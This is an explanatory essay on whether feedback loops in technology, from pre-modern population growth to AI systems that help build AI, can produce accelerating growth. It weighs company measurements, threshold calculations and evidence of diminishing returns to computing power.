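The record before 1500 is too poor to settle the matter. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the acceleration around the industrial revolution continued an older trend, and he thinks a single transition explains the record at least as well.

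The data sets are also less independent than they look. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023) reports that Angus Maddison's economic history relies heavily on population estimates by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the years before 1500. Kremer also relies on them, as does Hanson, through a series that Brad De Long built on Kremer's figures. McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman put together his own series, but his figure for world product in 10,000 B.C. is four million people, the same number Kremer uses, multiplied by $400 each, Maddison's estimate of subsistence income.

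One reader of Garfinkel's essay showed that the evidence for early acceleration is sensitive to the population estimate for A.D. 1. By the usual estimates, population grew faster between A.D. 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before. If the true population in A.D. 1 was 1.5 times the estimate, it grew more slowly in those 1,500 years than before. The reader still defended the continuous curve, because growth clearly sped up within the last 500 years, where the data are good, and a model with three exponentials fits that period badly.

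In a comment under the essay, Roodman accepted that the data are very bad and that growth may have sped up in episodes. He objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to production, when any feedback strength above one, including his own figure of 1.55, sends production to infinity. He also noted that Hanson's jumps would lead to infinity too if they kept coming at shorter and shorter intervals.

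So the acceleration since 1500 is well established, but its earlier course is largely unknown. Kremer's comparison of separated regions is useful because it depends only on how the regions ranked in 1500, not on ancient growth rates.

### Inventions made of other inventions

Kremer's model includes the number of ideas but not their composition. Many inventions combine earlier ones, so knowledge has a second feedback loop that does not run through population. A satellite navigation system, for example, combines atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, count at least 13 more basic components in such a system. An engineer who can obtain a finished atomic clock has far fewer parts to assemble.

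One study examined when it helps to turn a combination into a ready-made part. In its example, the components are the letters a, b, c and d, and the inventions are the ten English words that use only these letters, with repeats allowed. Only one word needs a single letter, so someone who draws one letter at random can make 0.25 words on average. If "ad" becomes a fifth component, four words need only one component, and the average rises to 0.8 words, 3.2 times as many. For someone who draws three components, however, the average falls from 4.25 words to 4, because the new part takes the place of a letter.

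Fink and Teimouri ran the same test on 38,970 English words, 56,498 recipes and 1,363 combinations of medical drugs. Only 3% of the letter combinations and a tiny fraction of the ingredient combinations were worth turning into parts, compared with 44% of the drug combinations. Of the useful combinations, 97 to 99% were themselves complete words, recipes or treatments. When Fink and Teimouri created twenty new parts one after another, each from the best available pair, the number of inventions someone could make from a random set of components rose by a factor of 2 to 28. This supports the idea that finished inventions make good building blocks. But the test doesn't include dates, so it doesn't measure how fast real inventors find the useful combinations.

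In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman examined how fast ideas can multiply when new ones come from pairing existing ones. With A ideas there are A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas make 499,500. If researchers start with 100 ideas, test every new pair in each round, and 1% of the pairs work, the number of ideas grows to about 150, 212, 324, 624, 2,044 and 20,980 over six rounds, which is much faster than exponential growth.

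But testing the pairs takes people and money. In this example, the sixth round requires 1.9 million tests. If researchers can carry out only 10,000 tests a round, they fall behind in the third round, and from then on they find about 100 new ideas a round, however many possible pairs there are. If their capacity grows by 3% a round, the number of ideas eventually grows by 3% a round too. Weitzman concluded that the capacity to develop ideas, rather than the supply of possible ideas, limits growth in the long run.

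In his model, that capacity grows exponentially because new ideas raise income and society spends a fixed share of its income on research. The loop therefore has a feedback strength of one in the long run, but only because each new idea costs about the same to develop and adds about the same amount to income. If ideas become more expensive to develop, as Jones's argument implies, the strength falls below one.

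## AI systems used to build AI systems

Since the 1960s, better technology has not produced more people at the rate it once did. AI that does research would restore this loop in another form, because a company with more chips could run more AI researchers. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, a machine that surpasses the cleverest people at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion", a line that Cunningham and colleagues quote.

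Good's argument is incomplete, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a machine twice as good does research twice as fast, and the first doubling takes a year. If every doubling needs three times as much work as the previous one, the second takes 1.5 years and the third 2.25, so progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the designing. If every doubling needs only 1.5 times as much work, the second takes nine months and the third just under seven, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of four years. Good's conclusion follows only if each doubling speeds up research by more than it increases the work needed for the next. The feedback strength f is about 0.4 when the work triples and 1.4 when it grows by half.

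Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three possibilities that Good treated as one. AI might become able to make improvements as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. AI progress might reach self-sustaining acceleration, speeding up without any growth in staff or computing power. Or it might approach infinity at a finite date, which they define as an intelligence explosion.

### From writing code to running experiments

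Companies train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a huge collection of examples. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of making a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and monitor the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run and what the results mean.

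Until 2023, people at Anthropic did all the work of building AI systems themselves. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and in 2025 they started using agents that could edit files and run code. By 2026 the agents could work for hours and hand parts of the job to other agents. Most experiments in AI research are programs, so an agent that can write and run code can also carry out experiments.

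Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs speed up far less.

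In a broader trial, agents worked on the open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results from 0%, for the weak supervisor alone, to 100%, for a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

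Choosing a good direction is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For the best model from five months earlier, the figure was 51%. But at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

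OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings from the company's own records. In January 2026, OpenAI's researchers used coding agents mainly to write code. By August, they were also using them much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. High-level planning was still a very small part of what the agents produced.

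### How the developers measure AI's share

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share is measured in lines of code, and some lines matter much more than others. The typical engineer was also adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it used to take half of the engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

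In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

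Individual output can rise much faster than a company's overall pace of research, which also depends on computing power, reviews and decisions. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but didn't believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is the company's judgement rather than a measurement, but it concerns the relevant quantity, the overall pace of research, and is much lower than the staff's fourfold estimate.

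In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The share was measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work using internal records, including messages between staff. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction for more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area.

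Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The index also measures how much of the work AI leads, not how much faster the work gets done. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest, or smaller, because people must still supervise the work that AI leads.

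OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

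The agents still need a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether they had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out tasks with an unclear outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown significantly too.

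### Why fast progress doesn't reveal a loop

People often cite the length of tasks that AI can complete as evidence that a self-improvement loop has started. METR measures each task by the time a skilled person needs for it, then finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, after earlier doubling every seven. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do twelve-hour tasks a year after that.

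Such short doubling times are possible without any loop, because AI companies have also increased their inputs very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of the leading companies grew two to three times a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3 times a year. If outside inputs triple every year, the formula for steady growth, n / (1 − f), gives a doubling time of 7.6 months for a technology with no feedback and 3.8 months for one with an f of 0.5. Task length isn't a direct measure of the technology's level, so we can't work out f from these numbers, but a doubling time of four months is compatible with a feedback strength well below one.

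Researchers often track effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little computing a model needs to reach a given level. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about three. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that growth came from using more computing power, and the rest came from better algorithms, which a growing number of researchers and experiments produced.

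The drop in doubling time from seven months to four could be due to a stronger feedback loop, but faster-growing inputs or a new training method could also explain it. Anthropic's three examples don't show acceleration either. Task length rose from four minutes to an hour and a half in the first year, which is 4.5 doublings, and then to twelve hours in the second, which is only three, although agents did much more of the work in the second year. Three models from one company are too few to show that progress slowed. METR is also running out of long tasks. It put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it could measure.

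The inputs to research also change as AI takes over the work. Sunehag notes that the amount of computing behind each improvement can rise while the human effort behind it falls. This speeds up progress if a shortage of researchers had been limiting it. Research productivity would appear to rise if measured against human effort alone, and to fall if measured against computing alone.

### Adding up the routes

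Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly. They draw it as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the ones it affects. Algorithmic efficiency and training compute affect the capabilities of AI systems. Those capabilities, along with human researchers, affect how fast algorithms improve, and these improvements add to algorithmic efficiency.

Two routes lead from algorithmic efficiency back to the speed of its own improvement. One is direct, because existing algorithms make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other goes through capabilities, since better algorithms make better AI, and better AI helps find algorithms. As with chips, the strengths multiply along a route and add up across routes, so growth accelerates by itself if

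direct effect + (efficiency → capabilities) × (capabilities → speed of improvement) > 1.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the direct effect is 0.5, that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.8%, and that 1% higher capabilities speed up improvement by 0.5%. The total is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9. With constant staff and computing power, each doubling would take about 7% longer than the last. If AI took over more of the research and the effect of capabilities on improvement rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the total would be 1.06. Each doubling would then take about 4% less time than the last, but the pace would not change suddenly as the total passed one.

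Earlier studies of software and AI algorithms found that the direct effect alone is too weak to keep growth accelerating. Whether AI progress can accelerate on its own therefore depends on the indirect effect through AI capabilities.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent measured

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three factors, which must exceed one:

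return to research × effect of capabilities on research × effect of algorithms on capabilities.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort is 1% higher. It includes the direct effect, and when growth is steady it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, so the return is one.

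They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Models trained with three times as much computing power score about seven points higher, so 1% more computing power adds about 0.065 points. They assume that 1% better algorithms add the same amount.

The remaining factor is how much one extra point speeds up research. If it raises research effort by about 15%, algorithms eventually become about 15% better, which adds 15 × 0.065 points, or roughly one more point. Each point then produces another, so 15% is the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

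Nobody has measured that effect for a single model, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it over a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. It was unclear then whether AI helped engineers, and one influential study by Joel Becker and others found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they produced four times as much with AI. If the whole gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

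A loop below the threshold would not make growth accelerate by itself, but it can still amplify outside improvements. At 9%, each extra point leads to about 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.34 of another, and so on. The total is about 2.4 points, including the first, so the loop would more than double the effect of an outside improvement in the long run.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It is based on the staff's fourfold estimate, and even a true fourfold gain for researchers would speed up research by less, because research also needs computing power. In August, Anthropic judged that its research was less than twice as fast with AI as without it, which would put the gain below about 4.4% a point. But the effect may have grown over time. If AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first eight points and four times as productive by the end of the next eight,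 the average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be about 13% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. In one cited estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the measured 9%. On the other hand, research effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew tenfold a year and algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 32%. The comparison between 9% and 15% is therefore a reasonable first estimate, but it doesn't rule out that the loop is already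 strong enough.

Older research on the trade-off between training and running models offers another way to estimate the missing factor. It suggests that one extra point on the index is worth roughly 15 to 30% more AI researchers. If companies spend their money efficiently, 1% more AI researchers should raise total research effort by 1% times the AI researchers' share of the research budget. To reach the 15% threshold, companies would then have to spend at least half, and possibly all, of their research budgets on running AI. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

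The estimate also leaves out a financial loop, like the one through solar panel customers. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. On the same figures, the research loop supplies about 0.6 of the required total of one. The financial loop would supply the rest if each extra point also raised a company's computing budget by about 6% and the company could buy proportionally more chips. Nobody has measured how much the budget actually rises. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending and may be betting on future models rather than rewarding the current ones. This loop is also slower, because suppliers need time to build chip factories and power stations.

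### Experiments that need computing power

Good imagined a machine that only had to think, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models. The main dispute about the loop is over how much more research they could do with the same number of chips.

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. This acceleration would come from better software and would not require more chips.

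In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined the main objection, which is that if each new idea needs its own large experiment, a thousand extra researchers will mostly wait for the computers. They used changes in wages and computing prices to try to estimate how easily companies can replace experiments with more thinking. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive.

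A standard formula from economics shows why the answer matters and why it is hard to find. Let L be the amount of research labour, human or AI, and E the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. Research output is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows what happens if AI provides 100 times as much labour while the computing power for experiments stays the same.

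| How easily labour replaces experiments | Research output | Effect of 1% more labour after the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 30 times | 0.9% |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 10 times | 0.5% |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 2 times | 0.01% |

Before the increase, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research in all three rows, so measuring the effect at that point would show no difference between them. The rows differ only when labour grows much faster than computing power. In the past both have grown quickly together, so the historical record is of limited use in telling the rows apart.

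Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and only 10% for the final training of its models. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI removes other limits. In August 2026, it restricted work on Astra, a new model, for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used more computing power for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This suggests that they had more experiments to run than their chips could handle.

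The benefit of better algorithms may also depend on computing power. Hans Gundlach and others found that much of the past progress in algorithms brought larger gains to models trained with a lot of computing power than to small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which capability equals training compute times the smaller of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With 100 units of training compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, to 1,000, adds nothing without more training compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, automating research would produce a burst of progress that would then stall until developers got more chips.

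A defender of the software loop can reply that researchers looked for algorithms that suit large computers because their companies kept buying larger ones. With a fixed number of chips, these researchers would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much it would help.

The best test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human staff, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

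People can be a bottleneck too. When Anthropic's agents began to write more code, the staff who had to review it couldn't keep up. Anthropic also found that its employees were producing far more new ideas and tools than it could pursue.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends on AI being good at improving algorithms, which is a fairly narrow skill. Computers can check many of the results, for example by timing a program, and this makes such tasks easier to automate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider that these narrow capabilities might accelerate while the broad capabilities that matter to most of the economy don't. AI might solve old problems in mathematics and write much better software but improve slowly at less well-defined work. Progress could also spread from narrow to broad capabilities, for example if AI discovered how models could learn from far fewer examples.

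Even within AI research, automation may help with some parts and not others. The loop might look strong at first, as the easy parts rapidly speed up, then weaken as the other parts take up most of the time, like the factory in the chip researchers example that never gets faster. Some algorithms also have little room left to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

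Cunningham and others at METR found something similar in a test on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible. They estimated from interviews that each 1% of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 of human work. An AI agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress levelled off after it had spent a few thousand dollars. The curve comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence, but it suggests that simply running agents for longer adds little. It also suggests that Anthropic's 52-fold speedup depended partly on the code Claude was given, which had plenty of easy improvements left, whereas competitors had already worked on NanoGPT for a long time.

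### The time it takes to go round the loop

A better model can't help with research until its makers have tested it, released it to their staff and built it into their tools. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay. Let x be the logarithm of an AI system's research capability, so that x rises by the same amount with each percentage gain. In the simplest case,

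dx/dt = r e^(−σ x(t)) e^(g x(t−τ))

where r is the pace that people, money and computing power set, σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder, and g measures how much a gain in capability speeds up research. The delay τ is the time before that help arrives. Burtsev calculates g by multiplying the possible benefit of better AI by the fraction that survives testing and ends up in the next system. An AI system could work without any human help and still contribute little if most of its results failed those tests.

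Burtsev divides g by σ to get a reproduction number R, which works like the one for an epidemic. Each small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle when R is above one, and to a smaller one when R is below one. Without the delay, the equation is the usual growth equation with a feedback strength f of 1 + g − σ, so R is above one exactly when f is. Here g and σ play the same roles as h and d do for chips, where the data fit an R of zero as well as an R of 0.7.

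The outside pace r does not affect R. A company with ten times the money and computing power would advance much faster, but each gain would contribute no more to the next one than before. So fast growth alone doesn't show that the loop is strong.

A loop can pass the critical point long before anyone notices. Suppose capability is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, σ is 0.5, the delay is six months and R is 1.1. A small lead then grows by about 4% a year and takes almost eighteen years to double. For the first few years, progress would look much the same as with an R of 0.9.

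The delay also limits how fast a strong loop can go. However much a company spends, a lead can't grow by more than a factor of R in each cycle. With an R of 2 and a six-month cycle, the lead takes at least six months to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that, for the same reason, capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one cycle rapidly approaches zero. Capability can still grow much faster than exponentially while remaining finite on every date. If it starts at 2 and squares itself every six months, for example, it reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 over two years.

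Burtsev also ran simulations in which progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods. He assumed a six-month delay and chose r so that AI would get halfway to the limit in 24 years without a loop. He calls the halfway point artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across most work, and the 80% point superintelligence. The table gives his results, with the highest value of R calculated from his formula.

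| Strength of the feedback | Highest R | Years to halfway | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

The table is useful for comparing cases, but its dates aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly progress gets harder. Even a weak loop in the table, with R never above 0.2, brings the 80% point forward by 22 years. A strong loop shortens the later stage much more than the earlier one, because its effect builds up.

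Without a loop, ten times the outside effort would cut the time to the halfway point from 24 years to 2.4. That is sooner than with the strongest loop in the table, so someone who compared only early progress would pick the wrong case. The case without a loop would take 9.6 years to reach 80%, compared with about five years for the case with the strongest loop.

In all of these simulations, R eventually falls below one as the remaining improvements become harder to find. A new method could raise the limit and start another burst. A loop can therefore be strong for a few years without producing lasting acceleration.

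The loop can also run between companies. Suppose there are two companies, and a gain at either one leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company's loop could sustain itself alone. But if both gain one unit, each gains 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1 units, in the next round, so the industry as a whole has an R of 1.1. Machine tools improved in a similar way when gun makers, sewing-machine makers and bicycle makers passed on their methods. Measurements inside a single company, such as Anthropic's 26%, could therefore miss part of the loop.

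## What exponential growth in computing has bought

A feedback loop can make a technology exponentially better without making it exponentially more useful. Nuclear bombs, for example, soon became more powerful than almost any target required. Computing is a fairer test of whether exponential growth in a technology normally leads to exponential benefits, because it has improved exponentially for decades and people have found uses for it in nearly every industry.

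### Claasen's law

Chip makers have a rule of thumb that transistor counts rise exponentially while the usefulness of the product rises only linearly. A footnote in the 2011 ITRS roadmap calls this the "Law of Observed Functionality" and describes it as notorious in consumer electronics, crediting a 1998 article by the engineer Theo Claasen, "The Logarithmic Law of Usefulness".

If T is the level of the technology and a is a constant, the law is

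usefulness = a × log₂ T

so each doubling of T adds the same amount, a. At the pace of Moore's law, usefulness rises by one step every two years, and the step from a billion transistors to two billion is no bigger than the step from a thousand to two thousand.

For usefulness to grow exponentially, the technology would have to grow far faster than exponentially. If usefulness doubled every decade, from 10 steps to 20 and then 40, the technology would have to go from about a thousand to a million in the first decade and to a trillion in the second. *Classen's law* (2009), a post on the blog The State of Me, gave this as a reason for not believing in a technological singularity, since engineers had found it hard enough to keep up Moore's law.

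The law is hard to test because nobody has a general measure of usefulness. It also can't be used to determine when a product has become twice as useful, because the answer depends on the unit. A memory of 128 megabytes is 7 doublings above one megabyte, and reaching 14 would take 128 times the capacity. The same memory is 17 doublings above one kilobyte, and reaching 34 would take 131,072 times the capacity. The law is only meaningful as a claim that each doubling adds the same amount of usefulness, and testing that requires a specific use with a measurable result.

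### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power for five such uses.

| Use | Gain from ten times the computing power | Growth in computing power per year | Variation in results that computing power explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 rating points | 38% | 88% |
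| Go programs | 246 rating points | 95% | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.33 °F | about 50% | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore oil wells | Success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 70% | 85% |

The chess figures are in Elo points, the unit of the rating system that chess federations use. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the points in a long match. If ten times the computing power adds 242 Elo points, each doubling adds 242 × log₁₀ 2, or about 73. A program should therefore score about 60% against the same program running on half the computing power. The computing power used by chess programs doubled every 2.2 years on average, which by this estimate added 34 Elo points a year, compared with an actual gain of 37.6.

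Chess programs need exponentially more computing to look further ahead. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so a program has to consider 10,000 lines of play to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. Weather forecasters face a similar problem because they divide the atmosphere into blocks. Halving the length of the blocks in all three dimensions means calculating eight times as many.

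The American weather agency, NOAA, reduced the average error of its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. At the rate in the table, cutting the error by another degree would require about a thousand times as much computing power. If the price of computing halves every two years, the agency could afford this in twenty years on the same budget. If prices stopped falling, it would have to spend about a thousand times as much on computing. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as Moore's law weakens.

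The percentages in the last column probably overstate computing power's contribution, because algorithms improved over the same years. In one test that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have played at the world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with vastly more computing power, so better algorithms must have contributed much more than the remaining 12%. But there is separate evidence that computing power helps. Deep Blue's designers estimated in advance that ten times the speed would add 200 points, which is close to 242, and NOAA tests the value of a faster computer by running its models for longer.

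The protein and oil results are weaker. Only 5 of about 200 papers on predicting protein shapes gave enough information to work out the computing power used. Thompson and colleagues had hoped to study four oil companies but had usable data only for BP. They found that BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year without more computing, since the company had already drilled the easier sites, and that growth in computing power added about 10 points a year. That leaves a net fall of about 4 points a year, which can't have lasted long because the success rate would soon have reached zero.

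These improvements also may not be linear. The forecast error can't keep falling by a third of a degree at a time, since nine more steps would bring it to zero. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a curve on which each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a fixed percentage, about 8%. This curve explains 92% of the variation, almost as much as the straight line. On it, exponential growth in computing does produce exponential progress, but the error falls by only about 1.5% a year.

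### Felten's savings account

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth in computing power does not bring equal growth in the things people value. Computing power had grown by 60% a year for several decades, improving about ten-billion-fold, but people had not become ten billion times happier. They value computing power for what it can improve, such as health, and each doubling helps less than one might hope. Felten compared progress in health to a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but too slowly for anyone to call it a wealth explosion.

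The curves that Thompson and colleagues fitted show a similar pattern. If a result is proportional to computing power raised to the power γ (gamma), its growth rate is roughly γ times that of computing power. In their fits, γ ranged from 0.02 for some weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil wells, so if computing power grew by 60% a year, the results would improve by between 1% and 5% a year. Such growth can still matter a great deal to an economy. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology has contributed more than a third of productivity growth since 1974, because computing has grown so much faster than other inputs.

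Felten's main example was chess, where ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for thirty years. Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo points is really exponential growth in quality. Felten agreed in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that one could define another rating, "ExpElo", with the same predictions and exponential growth. For instance, each doubling of computing power multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by about 1.5. He preferred Elo because people had chosen it to rate human players long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

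Another reader replied that only the order of the players is real and any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably right for chess, but not for tasks with a natural measure, such as the percentage of images a program misidentifies. His answer is fair, and it makes the weather records better evidence than the chess ratings. Chess also has a ceiling, because no program can play better than perfectly. Felten cited research that estimated the rating of perfect play at about 3,600, when the best programs were already at 3,400 to 3,500.

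He then applied the argument to Good's intelligence explosion. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers make only linearly faster progress. Let I be the machine's intelligence. Then

dI/dt = log I

and I grows roughly in proportion to t × log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. In the terms of the growth equation, the feedback strength f is 1/log I (using natural logarithms). It is about 0.14 when I is a thousand and 0.07 when I is a million, so the loop almost disappears as the machine improves.

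Felten found this plausible but didn't claim to have proved it. Chips have a much higher feedback strength, about 0.8, but this doesn't refute him, because the help that computers gave engineers may account for little of it.

### The steps that don't speed up

Even where faster computing has no diminishing returns, most work includes steps that computers don't speed up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 90 go on calculations and 10 on meetings and checks. If the calculations become instantaneous, the project takes 10 days. It runs ten times as fast, and no improvement in computers can make it faster than that. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If the calculations become s times as fast, the whole project becomes

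1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s)

times as fast. The table shows what happens if the speed of the calculations doubles every two years.

| Years | Speed of the calculations | Length of the project | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 days | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 55 days | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 32.5 days | 3.1 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.6 days | 6.4 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 10.1 days | 9.9 |

In the first two years, the project speeds up almost as much as the calculations. In the last twelve, the calculations become 64 times as fast, but the project becomes only about one and a half times as fast. For the whole project to keep doubling in speed, people would have to keep halving the time that the other steps take. They can sometimes do this by automating the checks, but each time they need a new invention rather than a faster computer.

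Drug development became more expensive even as computing became far cheaper. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Computers can search through possible molecules, but doctors still have to give the drug to patients and wait to see what happens. If a drug takes twelve years to develop and computers remove two years of searching (these are made-up numbers), development becomes only 1.2 times as fast. The time spent on trials limits what computing can gain, but it doesn't explain why costs rose. Scannell and colleagues considered other causes, such as stricter regulation and the difficulty of improving on existing drugs, and cheaper computing was clearly not enough to offset the rise.

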